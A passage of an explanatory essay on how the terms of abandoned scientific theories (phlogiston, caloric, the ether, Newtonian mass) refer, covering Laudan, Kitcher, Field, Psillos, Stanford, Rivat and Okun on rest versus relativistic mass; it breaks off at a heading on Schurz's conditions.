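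Caloric was Lavoisier's own material of heat, and he listed it among the elements. It was a weightless fluid whose particles repel one another, which explains why heat spreads from hot bodies to cold ones and why bodies expand as they warm. It could also be latent, bound up in a substance without warming it. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this idea to correct the speed of sound. Newton's formula, the square root of pressure over density, gives about 290 metres per second for air at room temperature, but the true figure is about 343. Laplace reasoned that a sound wave squeezes latent caloric out of the air as it compresses it. This warms the air, which then pushes back harder than Newton had allowed. In modern notation,

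*v* = √(*γP*/*ρ*),

where *P* is pressure, *ρ* is density and *γ*, about 1.4 for air, measures the extra stiffness. The square root of 1.4 is about 1.18, which raises 290 to 343.

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, applied caloric to steam engines. He thought that caloric drives an engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one, as falling water drives a mill, and that none of it is used up. An ideal engine can also run in reverse, using work to return caloric to the hot body. If another engine got more work from the same fall, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, returning all the caloric to the hot body with work left over, and the cycle could repeat forever. Carnot took that to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine can get more work from the same fall than the ideal one. His conclusion is correct and became a foundation of thermodynamics, but one of his premises is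 false. An engine gives the cold body less heat than it takes from the hot one, and the difference becomes work. Later physicists therefore had to prove the result another way.

The ether was the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who made the wave theory of light successful in the 1810s and 1820s, thought of light as an oscillation of the ether's molecules. His theory had the strange consequence that the centre of a circular disc's shadow should be bright. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves that bend round the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Experiments do show this bright spot.

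### Laudan's list

These successes are a problem for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true and that their central terms refer to real things. Realists often argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of twelve theories that were once successful and well confirmed but whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing. The list includes phlogiston, caloric and two ethers, one for light and one for electromagnetism. It also includes spontaneous generation, the crystalline spheres of medieval astronomy, the four humours of medicine and the vital forces of physiology.

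The theories on the list were not equally successful. The theory of humours never produced a prediction like that of the bright spot, so a realist could give it up easily. Some realists restrict their claim to "mature" sciences, but Laudan points out that they tend to define a mature science as one whose theories carry over into their successors, which makes the claim true by definition. The restriction would also hardly exclude the ether, since Maxwell, whose equations still describe light, thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

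Laudan also gives examples of the reverse, theories whose terms referred but which failed for a long time. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because atomic theory explained so little, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years. So how well a theory predicts is a poor guide to whether its central terms refer. Likewise, a trained predictor's accurate forecasts don't show which of its variables correspond to anything real, or that any of them matches an object people would recognise.

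### Nothing at all, or whatever caused the effects

Whether Laudan's verdicts are right depends on how words get their reference. On a descriptive account, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Phlogiston was described as the substance that burning bodies give off. No substance fits that description, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. McDowell notes that philosophers usually read Kuhn as holding a view of this kind, which leads to incommensurability because scientists who attached a new description to an old word would be talking about something else.

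Scientists' descriptions nearly always turn out to be partly wrong. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was false, yet few people would say that he was talking about nothing. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, explains why shortening the description does not solve this problem. Reference fails at almost every change of theory if it depends on a full description, but a minimal description may fit several quite different things.

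The causal theory of reference avoids this because it makes a term's reference independent of most of what people believe. Where nobody can point to a sample, as with the ether, the term refers to whatever causes the effects that scientists introduced it to explain. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg used this idea against Laudan in 1982. They argued that a realist may say "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, since the field plays the causal role that physicists had assigned to the ether.

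But then it is hard to see how any term could fail to refer. Hao observes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that if "phlogiston" means whatever causes combustion, it referred to oxygen, and "phlogiston exists" is trivially true. The phlogiston theory's main claim would become "burning bodies give off oxygen", which is the opposite of what happens. Hilary Putnam, who helped to found the causal theory, tried to prevent this with a principle of the benefit of the doubt, by which we should let past scientists correct their descriptions in reasonable ways. Bohr's correction was reasonable, while turning phlogiston into oxygen would not be. That matches most people's judgement, but, as Hao says, Putnam gives no test of what is reasonable.

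### Translating Priestley one use at a time

Philip Kitcher's answer was that the same word can get its reference in different ways on different occasions, depending on what the speaker mainly intends. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) calls the full set of these ways the term's "reference potential". A speaker may mean a sample, whatever produced a certain effect, or whatever fits a theoretical description. A translator has to work out which it is each time, and then use the modern name for the thing, if there is one.

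Kitcher's best-known example is Priestley's "dephlogisticated air". In 1774 Priestley focused sunlight on mercury calx and collected the gas that came off. Things burned in it unusually well. He inferred that the gas contained no phlogiston and could therefore take up a great deal from anything burning in it, hence the name. Here are three of his claims, shortened and translated by Kitcher's method.

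| Priestley's claim | What "dephlogisticated air" gets its reference from | Modern translation |
|---|---|---|
| Dephlogisticated air is five or six times better than common air for breathing and burning. | The gas he had collected | Oxygen is five or six times better than common air for breathing and burning. |
| Dephlogisticated air and inflammable air, exploded together, produce water or nitric acid. | The gas he put in the vessel | Oxygen and hydrogen, exploded together, produce water or, with nitrogen present, nitric acid. |
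| Dephlogisticated air is air without the substance that burning bodies give off. | The theoretical description | None, because burning bodies give off no such substance. |

The first claim is quite accurate, since air is about a fifth oxygen. The method explains how Priestley could discover so much with a false theory, because many of his reports were about the gas he was handling. It also gives a sensible result for Fresnel, who referred to high-frequency electromagnetic waves when he used "light wave" to mean light, whatever light might be, but referred to nothing when he meant an oscillation of ether molecules.

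*Reference natural kinds and elements* reports that "dephlogisticated air" translated virtually exactly into the other names for oxygen, although no term in the new chemistry translated "dephlogisticated" on its own. It suggests that the full name translated better because chemists meant the name of a gas to help others make and study it themselves.

Kitcher's method requires the translator to tell the uses apart, which is often hard. Priestley believed that the gas in his vessel was air without phlogiston, so he had no reason to decide whether he meant the gas or whatever fit that description. One way to settle it is to ask which he would have given up if he had learned that they were different. For the first two claims in the table, he would surely have given up the theory. But many of his sentences both describe an experiment and explain it, and for those there may be no right answer.

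### What this kind of translation loses

Kuhn objected that a text translated in this way no longer makes sense as a whole. The original connects its claims through the word "phlogiston", but the translation refers to oxygen in one sentence and hydrogen in another, and leaves a gap in a third, so a reader cannot see why anybody would have held these beliefs together. Chemists had also learned "phlogiston" together with words such as "principle", meaning an ingredient that gives bodies their characteristic qualities, and modern chemistry has no single word for that either.

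Priestley's comment on the lead experiment makes the problem concrete. Whatever the calx had absorbed, he said, "could be no other than" what chemists all called phlogiston. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Only phlogiston turns a calx into metal.
2. Inflammable air turns lead calx into metal.
3. So inflammable air is phlogiston.

The argument is valid, though its first premise is false. In that premise, "phlogiston" means the substance described by the theory, so the translator has to leave a gap. In the conclusion, it might also mean the gas in the vessel, which was hydrogen. If the translator writes "hydrogen" there, an important claim in chemistry becomes the trivial "hydrogen is hydrogen". Leaving a gap in both places preserves the argument's form, but the reader then has to learn the word "phlogiston", and Kuhn doesn't count that as translation.

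The psychologist Susan Carey has used the same two points to argue that phlogiston texts are untranslatable. She says that explaining the old word is language teaching, and that a text that keeps switching words is too disjointed to count as a translation. Edward, in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*, doubts that she can use both points together. If a translation only has to express the same propositions, it can be disjointed. If it has to help rival scientists understand each other, a little language teaching is enough to let them continue their argument.

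Edward is probably right that no single purpose rules out both options. But the lead experiment shows that disjointedness can spoil an argument as well as affect how a text feels. Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who asks a reporter a single question about one vessel of gas loses very little, but someone checking how a model reached its conclusion needs the connections between its statements, which a series of correct answers could leave out.

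### Whether chemists should have kept the words

The several translations of "phlogiston" also make it less obvious that chemists had to drop the word. Chang argues that they abandoned phlogiston too completely, and that historians have judged it unfairly by listing its failures without listing Lavoisier's. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. He also thought that the heat of a fire is caloric released from oxygen gas as the gas condenses. Yet gunpowder burns without air, using oxygen already in solid form, and burning charcoal gives out plenty of heat although its product is a gas. Chang finds it hard to say which theory fitted the evidence of the 1780s better.

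Chemists did not all abandon phlogiston at once. Chang cites the historian Douglas Allchin, who found that many of them accepted oxygen to explain weights but kept phlogiston for what we would now call energy. Some supporters of the new chemistry saw less of a break with the old than its reputation suggests. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who accepted the oxygen theory but wrote in 1788 that the matter of heat was the same thing "whether we call it phlogiston, caloric, or in plain English, fire".

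Electrons, discovered a century later, are another candidate for what "phlogiston" referred to. A passage quoted in *Lost in innovation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that chemists now understand oxidation and reduction as the loss and gain of electrons, an "almost imponderable substance" that behaves much as phlogiston was meant to. On this view, the phlogiston chemists were right that a metal gives something up when it turns into calx. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, accepts that the word sometimes referred to hydrogen but rejects free electrons, because reading them into the old texts distorts the past. That seems fair, since Priestley had handled hydrogen and called it phlogiston, but nobody in the 1780s had isolated an electron. The parallel with electrons still shows that phlogiston chemists had found a real pattern, which Gerhard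 Schurz's work on counterparts treats more exactly.

Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that phlogiston theory correctly described part of the causal structure of the world. He also argues that some of its central terms can be said to refer, but that whether they do is not the main issue for realists. He thinks realists should defend the structure.

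Even so, chemists probably could not have kept phlogiston unchanged. Its defenders disagreed about what it was, and their late versions of the theory either had problems of their own or included claims that other phlogiston chemists rejected. Its proposed modern equivalents include energy, hydrogen and electrons, so chemists who kept the word would have had to choose one of these or give the word several meanings.

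"Caloric", too, has more than one translation. When Laplace says that compressed air gives up caloric, a modern reader can mostly think of heat. But in Carnot's argument, caloric passes through the engine without loss, and heat does not. In an ideal engine, the quantity that passes through without loss is entropy, the heat divided by the absolute temperature at which it flows. The word has two translations because its users had one concept for two roles, not because they were confused. Work that began with Joseph Black's separation of heat from temperature eventually showed that different quantities fill those roles.

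Votsis and Schurz (2011), in *A Frame Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, tested which of the caloric theory's successful claims survive in the kinetic theory, and concluded that the surviving content is structural. Philosophers still argue about whether the idea that heat is a material fluid contributed to those successes. Cañas traces part of the dispute to conflicting readings of what Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material.

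Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what we might now be saying if physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether". He argues that a word's survival is partly an accident. Physicists can keep a word through a radical change of theory, or drop it even though much of the theory survives. A list of abandoned words, such as Laudan's, is therefore weak evidence about how much of the old theories was wrong.

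### Hybrid theories of reference

Kitcher lets some uses of a term refer through a description and others through a cause. A hybrid theory requires both at once. In the version that Stathis Psillos published in 2012, a term *t* that scientists introduce to explain phenomena *φ* refers to *x* if and only if

*x* causes *φ*, and *D*(*x*),

where *D* describes how *x* is supposed to bring the phenomena about. Stanford and Kitcher also developed a theory combining causes and descriptions, for natural kind terms in general, in 2000.

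Under Psillos's condition, "phlogiston" does not refer to oxygen, as expected. Oxygen helps cause combustion, but a burning body does not release it, so it fails *D*. He also concludes that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, because both are structures that carry light waves at a finite speed. He treats the belief that the ether was mechanical as not needed for that role. Rivat disagrees because he considers being mechanical and made of molecules essential to the ether. Without those properties, he argues, the description is so general that it might also fit space filled with photons.

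Hao identifies this as the main unsolved problem for hybrid theories. *D* must contain enough to rule out most candidates, but not so much that nothing satisfies it. Psillos had relied on scientists to put in about the right amount, but the case of the electron suggests that they don't. Early experimenters reconstructed an electron's path through a cloud chamber on the confident assumption that it has a definite position at all times, but according to quantum mechanics it has no such position.

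Hao's solution is to include the experiment in the description. "Whatever leaves these tracks in a chamber built like this" was exactly true of electrons then and still is. In the same way, Priestley referred to oxygen because he had isolated it, and his method still isolates it. Hao adds that the old theory must also have explained something about how the experiment works. How much it must have explained is unclear. Priestley's explanation of why things burned so well in his new gas was wrong, and so was his explanation of how inflammable air turned calx into lead. If the first mistake does not stop him from referring to oxygen, it is hard to see why the second should stop him from referring to hydrogen when he says "phlogiston".

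Perhaps no single theory of reference suits every case. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* suggests that different chemical theories may need incompatible theories of reference to explain how each describes the world.

### Choosing the surviving terms in advance

Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) argues that these accounts let old terms refer to something, but in a way that doesn't help realists. Hardin and Rosenberg can say that "ether" referred, but only if it did so whatever physicists believed about it. Kitcher can say that Priestley often referred to oxygen, but mainly when Priestley set his theory aside. Realists want to persuade us that current theories describe the unobservable world correctly, and people can refer to things they are badly wrong about.

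Psillos does require part of the theory to be true, but Stanford thinks Psillos can choose that part only because he knows what came later. The scientists who held these theories chose differently. Psillos says the ether didn't have to be mechanical to serve its purpose, but Maxwell thought it did. He argued that if energy leaves one body and reaches another some time later, a "medium or substance" must hold it in between, and he could not conceive of energy existing at a point of empty space. Lavoisier likewise found it hard to conceive of heat without "a real, material substance" that pushes the particles of bodies apart.

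Stanford's example from biology is August Weismann, who argued in 1892 that the cells of the body could not differ as they do if they all carried the same hereditary material. Nearly all of them do, but they use different parts of it. In each case a leading scientist misjudged which features of a theoretical entity were essential, and we have no obvious reason to think that we are better at judging this.

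Some realists defend only the mathematics of past theories, since Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface transmits survived the loss of the ether. Stanford replies that an equation can survive without describing the structure its author thought it described. His example is Francis Galton's law of inheritance, under which each parent contributes a quarter of a person's hereditary makeup, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on back. Geneticists can still recover Galton's predictions as averages over a population, but they do not regard his fractions as a basic fact about how inheritance works.

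Rivat accepts the challenge and proposes a rule that scientists could apply before a theory is replaced. It restricts a term's reference to the theory's domain of success, the range of circumstances in which its predictions come out right. A term refers to something if three conditions hold:

1. Scientists use the term for a cause of certain observed phenomena, and that cause lies within the range over which the theory is accurate.
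2. The cause fits the theory's core explanation of those phenomena.
3. That explanation applies to the same range, and makes no claims beyond it.

Ernest Rutherford's atomic nucleus is a clear case. In the early 1910s Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and some bounced back. He concluded that an atom has a small, heavy, positively charged centre. The energy of the particles limited how much detail the experiment could reveal, so it supported the claim that the nucleus is compact but not that it is a point. By Rivat's rule, "nucleus" referred to the compact charge, and it still did after physicists found protons and neutrons inside.

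The rule works best for theories that contain some indication of where they will fail. Galileo's law says that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate *g*. Rivat adds correction terms that grow with the height *z*:

acceleration = −*g*(1 + *a*₁(*z*/*z*₀) + *a*₂(*z*/*z*₀)² + …).

Here *z*₀ is the unknown height at which the law breaks down, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are unknown numbers that physicists assume to be roughly 1 in magnitude. Suppose physicists measure gravity 100 metres up and find it weaker by about 3 parts in 100,000. Taking *a*₁ to be −1 gives a *z*₀ of roughly 3,200 kilometres. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the earth's centre, so the relevant scale is the earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. The estimate is within a factor of two of that, and someone could have made it without Newton's theory. Well below *z*₀ the corrections are tiny whatever their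 cause, so Rivat expects the terms that apply there to survive a new theory.

By the same rule, nineteenth-century physicists had reason at the time to trust the term "light wave" but not "luminiferous ether". Interference and diffraction gave them good evidence that light behaves like a wave over fairly large distances, and this held for every kind of ether they proposed. They could not test what the ether was made of at very small distances. Similarly, phlogiston chemists could have used "principle of combustion" for whatever passes between a burning body and its surroundings, without specifying the direction. The term "phlogiston" implied that it leaves the body, and they had no independent evidence for that.

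This is the most promising reply to Stanford among those considered here, because it replaces the scientists' sense of what is essential with a record of what they had tested. It would also have given scientists good reason, before the theories were abandoned, to trust the reports about gases and waves more than the explanations of them. But it fits the historical cases less well than it fits gravity. The claim that phlogiston comes out of a burning body concerns flasks and metals of ordinary size. Rivat calls the claim too "fine-grained" for the evidence, and admits that chemistry needs a looser notion of range than physics does. Maxwell's argument for a material medium does not depend on small distances either, since it applies to energy travelling between bodies any distance apart. A rule based on scale can give a reason not to believe in the ether's molecules, but it is less clear that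 it would have given Maxwell a reason to do without a medium.

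## Mass in Newton's physics and in relativity

Chemists gave up the word "phlogiston", but physicists have used "mass" ever since Isaac Newton introduced it in his *Principia* of 1687. Newton defined it as the quantity of matter in a body, which depends on the body's density and volume. In 1905 Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity changed the laws in which the word appears, leaving physicists with two quantities that each behave like Newton's mass in some ways but not others. Few people would deny that Newton was referring to something, but it is much harder to say which of the two quantities he meant, since he had no reason to tell them apart.

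### How students learn the word

Kuhn described in detail how students learn "mass", "force" and "weight", his favourite group of connected words. The students begin with a vocabulary for objects, places, speeds and accelerations. Teachers then introduce the new words through examples and laws, and rarely through definitions.

Stretched springs and straining muscles exert forces. Some motions also show that a force is acting, but students have to unlearn their first ideas about which ones do. Children, like Aristotle's followers, think that a thrown stone is being forced along, while a falling stone or a spinning top moves by itself. For a Newtonian all three are forced, because only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs no force. Kuhn remembered a lecturer demonstrating this by sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass. Students then learn to measure forces with a spring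 balance, which requires two more laws: a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and it pulls back on a weight exactly as hard as the weight pulls on it.

After that, Kuhn describes two routes to "mass":

- The student accepts Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, as a description of how bodies move, and uses it to measure mass. If a force of 10 newtons accelerates a trolley at 5 metres per second per second, the trolley's mass is 2 kilograms. The law of gravity then comes as a discovery about masses measured in this way.
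- The student accepts the law of gravity and measures mass by gravitational attraction. Now *F* = *ma* is the discovery.

On either route, weight is the force of gravity on a body, so it depends on where the body is. The trolley weighs about 20 newtons on the earth and a little over 3 on the moon. A spring balance would show the difference, but a pan balance would not, because it compares masses.

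Students who took different routes agree about every trolley and planet, so they may never notice the difference. The difference would matter if the theory began to fail, for example by wrongly predicting the motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. Someone who had learned "mass" through *F* = *ma* could consider changing the law of gravity, but could not change *F* = *ma* without disturbing the meaning of "mass". Someone who had taken the other route could consider changing *F* = *ma*, but not the law of gravity. If both laws have to change, nobody can state the change in the old vocabulary. Kuhn thought this had happened with Einstein. Physicists can still write formulas that look like corrected versions of Newton's two laws, but some of the symbols no longer stand for what they used to.

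### Rest mass and relativistic mass

A body's *rest mass*, *m*₀, is its mass as measured by someone moving along with it. Its *relativistic mass* is

*m* = *γm*₀, where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Here *v* is the body's speed relative to the observer and *c* is the speed of light. Relativistic mass therefore depends on the observer's state of motion, or frame of reference, while rest mass is the same in every frame.

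At low speeds *γ* is about 1 + *v*²/2*c*². For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, *v*/*c* is about 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the two masses differ by about 3.5 parts in 10¹³, or 0.07 milligrams for a 200-tonne aircraft. At 0.6*c* the square root is √0.64, or 0.8, and *γ* is 1.25, so a ball with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. The physicist Lev Okun's *The theory of relativity and the Pythagorean theorem* (2008) gives a proton's rest energy as 938 million electronvolts, and the total energy it can reach in the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as about 7 trillion electronvolts. At that energy, its relativistic mass is about 7,460 times its rest mass.

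Nobody in Newton's time could have detected the difference. Physics textbooks often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at speeds much lower than light's. Kuhn denied this in 1962, in a passage that Norton (2017) quotes in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*. He argued that the laws derived this way still refer to mass in Einstein's sense, which differs from Newton's: "Newtonian mass is conserved; Einsteinian is convertible with energy." Kuhn insisted that the two concepts differ even at low speeds, where they can be measured in the same way.

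Feyerabend drew a different contrast, between classical mass as a property of the body alone and relativistic mass as a relation between the body and a frame. Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, expresses this with functions, where classical mass takes a body and a unit and returns a number, and relativistic mass also takes a frame. According to *The Newtonian Limit*, the historian of physics Max Jammer agreed with Kuhn and Feyerabend, and treated rest mass as just a particular case of relativistic mass. But Feyerabend's contrast holds only if "mass" in relativity means relativistic mass, because rest mass, like Newton's mass, does not depend on the observer.

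Kuhn's account of learning holds up better, because his two routes give different results at high speed. Suppose someone measures the mass of the ball moving at 0.6*c* by pushing it and applying *F* = *ma*. A sideways push gives *γm*₀, or 1.25 kilograms, but a push from behind gives *γ*³*m*₀, or about 1.95. Physicists in the early twentieth century called these the transverse and longitudinal masses. Using gravity gives yet another result. Okun shows that the sun's gravity acts on a photon, a particle of light, as if its mass were twice its energy divided by *c*². Observations of starlight passing the sun during the eclipse of 1919 confirmed the resulting deflection. So neither of the student's ways of measuring mass reliably gives rest mass or relativistic mass at high speed.

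### Field's partial denotation

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact settles which quantity Newton's word "mass" referred to. Two of the Newtonians' firm beliefs about mass support conflicting answers.

1. "Mass is the same in every frame" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.
2. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass, since in relativity a body's momentum is *γm*₀*v*. For the ball at 0.6*c*, this is 25% more than *m*₀*v*.

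Newton could have kept either belief by giving up the other, and nothing in his usage shows which he should have given up. Saying that his word denoted nothing would be worse, because then he would never have said anything true about the mass of a planet. Field concluded that "mass" *partially denoted* both quantities.

He also gave a rule for deciding which sentences containing "mass" are true. A sentence is true if it is true both when "mass" is read as rest mass throughout and when it is read as relativistic mass throughout. It is false if it is false on both readings, and otherwise it is neither true nor false.

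| Sentence | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter has more mass than the earth. | True | True | True |
| Mass is the same in every frame. | True | False | Neither |
| Mass is the same in every frame, and momentum is mass times velocity. | False | False | False |

The last row shows how Newton's mechanics can be false although neither of these two beliefs is false by itself, and why the rule requires a single reading of "mass" throughout. A translator who used rest mass in the first half of the sentence and relativistic mass in the second would make the sentence true in modern physics and hide Newton's mistake. Kitcher could let the reference of "dephlogisticated air" change because Priestley's intentions differed from one sentence to the next, but it is hard to find a similar difference in how Newton used "mass".

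In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field points out an earlier case of the same thing. People before Newton said that one thing was "heavier than" another without distinguishing mass from weight. Suppose a 12-kilogram rock is on the moon and a 3-kilogram rock is on the earth. The first has more mass, but it weighs about 19 newtons and the second weighs about 29. Field thinks there is no fact about which rock is heavier in the old sense. If the first rock had both more mass and more weight, it would be heavier in that sense.

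Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" had been undecided, and Einstein discovered the same about "more massive than". Field added that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, and if so, some of our own words are undecided now. Stephen Leeds, another philosopher, accepted this for the words of earlier theories but not for ours. He seems to have thought that, for our own words, statements such as "'mass' refers to mass" more or less define reference. Field replied that this statement stays true whichever quantity we assign to "mass", as long as we adjust "refers" to match, so we can't use it to determine which quantity that is. If Field is right, asking people what they mean by a word will not always help, even if they answer sincerely.

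Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientific definitions are generally imprecise, but that this does not normally leave it undecided what a term refers to. "Mass" is unusual because it has two good candidates for what it refers to, and they agree almost perfectly in every case Newtonian physicists had examined.

### Whether Newton meant rest mass

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in *Against indeterminacy* (1977) that Newton's word denoted rest mass all along. One consideration in favour of this view is that rest mass can satisfy both of the beliefs that Field set against each other, given a suitable notion of velocity. The relativistic momentum *γm*₀*v* can be grouped in two ways:

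(*γm*₀) × *v* or *m*₀ × (*γv*).

The first grouping is relativistic mass times ordinary velocity. In the second, *γv* is the distance the body covers divided by the time that passes on a clock carried with it, which runs slow in relativity. The ball travelling at 0.6*c* covers 0.6 light-seconds for each second on the observer's clock, but 0.75 for each second on its own. Its momentum is 0.75 either way, as 1.25 × 0.6 or as 1 × 0.75. With the second grouping, momentum is mass times velocity and mass is the same in every frame, as Newton thought. Physicists arrive at this grouping when they treat space and time together as four dimensions.

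That makes rest mass a good translation, but it doesn't quite show that Newton meant it. He didn't distinguish the two velocities either, because he thought a clock carried with the ball would agree with one left behind. Field's later paper allows for pairs of words in which neither has a settled referent, but choosing a referent for one fixes the referent of the other. If "mass" and "velocity" are linked in this way, "momentum is mass times velocity" becomes true on both readings, and the last sentence in the table changes from false to neither true nor false. Newtonians normally timed moving bodies with clocks that stayed behind, which favours ordinary velocity, but they would have seen no reason to insist on it. The two ways of grouping the momentum support Kuhn's remark, made in a note, that the most significant change between Newton and Einstein was in the words for space and time, and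 that it spread from there to the words of mechanics.

Okun thought that physicists should stop using relativistic mass altogether. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, maintains that relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian one, which does not vary with velocity. He objects first that relativistic mass is just a body's energy divided by *c*². Any instrument that measures one measures the other, so the second name tells us nothing new. Rest mass, by contrast, is a property of the body that every observer can calculate from its energy *E* and momentum *p*, using

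*m*₀²*c*⁴ = *E*² − *p*²*c*².

Okun also thinks the concept misleads people, including physicists. Two electrons have equal rest masses, so in a head-on collision a fast electron can stop and give all its kinetic energy to one at rest. A colleague told Okun of a well-known physicist who had trouble seeing this. If the fast electron is thought of as thousands of times more massive, the collision looks like a baseball bat hitting a ping-pong ball, and the bat should keep most of its energy.

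In *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year*, Okun calls relativistic mass a "pedagogical virus" and complains that well-known authors, including Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose, have helped spread it. The physicist Matt Strassler was a student at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center around 1989 when Okun came to speak on an advanced topic. Okun first gave his audience a short test on the two kinds of mass. Only one person answered correctly, so he replaced the talk with a lesson on mass.

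Einstein wrote in a letter that it was not proper to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body, but the translation of his advice is disputed. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov objects to a well-known English version of the passage because it gives the German *daneben* as "instead of" when the word means "besides".

Okun's arguments are good reasons for physicists to prefer rest mass today, but they are weaker evidence about Newton, who could not have considered them. They do count somewhat against Kuhn. Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, argues that the move away from relativistic mass is hard to fit with Kuhn's holistic picture of scientific change. Physicists who made the move kept Einstein's theory and changed only which quantity they called "mass", which brought their usage closer to Newton's.

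### Adding up the mass of two photons

Newton's mass adds up as a quantity of matter should, so 2 kilograms of flour and 3 kilograms of flour make 5 kilograms. The rest masses of moving things do not add up this way, which Newton would probably have found stranger than anything about momentum. Okun illustrates the difference with two photons, each with energy *E*, momentum *E*/*c* and no rest mass.

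1. Suppose that the photons fly apart in opposite directions. Their energies add up to 2*E*, but their momenta cancel.
2. The formula for rest mass applies to the pair as well as to each photon. With a total energy of 2*E* and a total momentum of zero, it gives the pair a rest mass of 2*E*/*c*².
3. Now suppose that they fly in the same direction. The total energy is still 2*E*, but the total momentum is 2*E*/*c*, and the formula gives zero.

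Two particles with no rest mass can have rest mass as a system, and the amount depends on the angle between their paths. If each particle has energy *E* and the angle is 60 degrees, the system's rest mass is *E*/*c*².

When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, at low speed, the two can turn into a pair of photons that fly apart. Neither photon has rest mass, but the pair has a rest mass of two electron masses, as the electron and positron did together. Okun concludes that mass in relativity is conserved but not additive.

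This makes Kuhn's contrast between conserved and convertible mass too simple. The rest mass of an isolated system stays constant, as Newton's mass did, but the sum of the rest masses of its parts can change. *most famous equation* (2013) uses the example of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nucleus decays into a helium nucleus and two lighter particles. The products' rest masses add up to slightly less than the original mass, by the equivalent of about 0.0186 million electronvolts. The decay products taken together, with their motion included, still have the rest mass of the original nucleus, though a textbook may say that the missing mass has "turned into" energy of motion. A Newtonian would have seen no need to say whether "the total mass" meant the mass of the whole system or the sum of the masses of its parts.

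Relativistic mass does add up. Two photons of energy *E* each have a relativistic mass of *E*/*c*², and the pair has 2*E*/*c*² regardless of their directions. Khrapko defends relativistic mass partly for this reason in *What is mass?*, where he calls quantities that do not add up "a serious intellectual burden".

Additivity therefore counts against Earman and Fine's view. Newton's mass was the same in every frame and equal to the sum of the masses of a body's parts, and neither modern quantity has both properties at high speed. Rest mass may still be the more useful translation for a modern reader, but Field's verdict seems closer to what Newton believed. For Norton, the answer depends on how close together the possible referents are. If they are far apart, the two theories agree well enough at low speed to refer to the same property, but if they are close together, even a slight disagreement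 changes the referent.

### Sentences that translate safely at low speed

Much of what a Newtonian says about ordinary objects has the same truth value whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. "This airliner has a mass of 200 tonnes, to the nearest gram" is one example, because the airliner's two masses differ by less than a tenth of a milligram. "Its momentum is its mass times its velocity, to one part in a billion" is true on both readings. Even the rest masses of slow bodies add up almost exactly, with a relative error of the order of *v*²/*c*².

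Energy stored inside a body also contributes to its rest mass, so Newton's treatment of mass can fail even at low speed. Okun calculates that when methane burns, the total mass of the molecules falls by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁰, and that ice gains about 3.7 parts in 10¹² as it melts. These changes are too small to measure directly, so Lavoisier could safely treat mass as additive and constant in chemistry. But a proton and a neutron bound together in a nucleus have about one part in a thousand less mass than they have apart, even when the nucleus is at rest.

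Other sentences require a choice between rest mass and relativistic mass, however precise the instruments are. Exact general claims, such as "the mass of a body never depends on its motion", clearly do, and so do some claims about slow and familiar things. Heating a sealed, stationary container of gas increases the mass of the gas as a whole on either reading. But whether each molecule gains mass depends on the reading, because its relativistic mass rises with its average speed while its rest mass stays the same. The size of the difference between the two masses also depends on the frame of reference. Relative to a proton in the collider, the airliner is moving at almost the speed of light, and its relativistic mass is thousands of times its rest mass. A Newtonian who called the airliner slow would usually mean slow relative to the ground, but would see no need to say so.

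Suppose a Newtonian asks whether the accelerator has increased the proton's mass. "Yes" and "no" are both misleading, because each picks a meaning the question did not have. A reporter could do better by describing two measurements in words the Newtonian already uses. Dividing the proton's momentum by its velocity now gives about 7,460 times what it gave before, but someone travelling alongside the proton would find its mass unchanged. The Newtonian could follow each statement, but he would think they contradicted each other until he learned some relativity.

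## When a new theory must contain a counterpart of an old term

Laudan thought that old theories correspond to their successors mainly in mechanics, with no systematic pattern in the rest of science. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz disagreed. In 2009 he published a proof that, under certain conditions, a theory that replaces a successful one must contain counterparts of some of the older theory's terms, however different the two theories are. A counterpart is an expression in the newer theory that matches the older term wherever the older theory worked. This is probably the most exact statement so far of when a translation must exist.

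### Schurz's conditions

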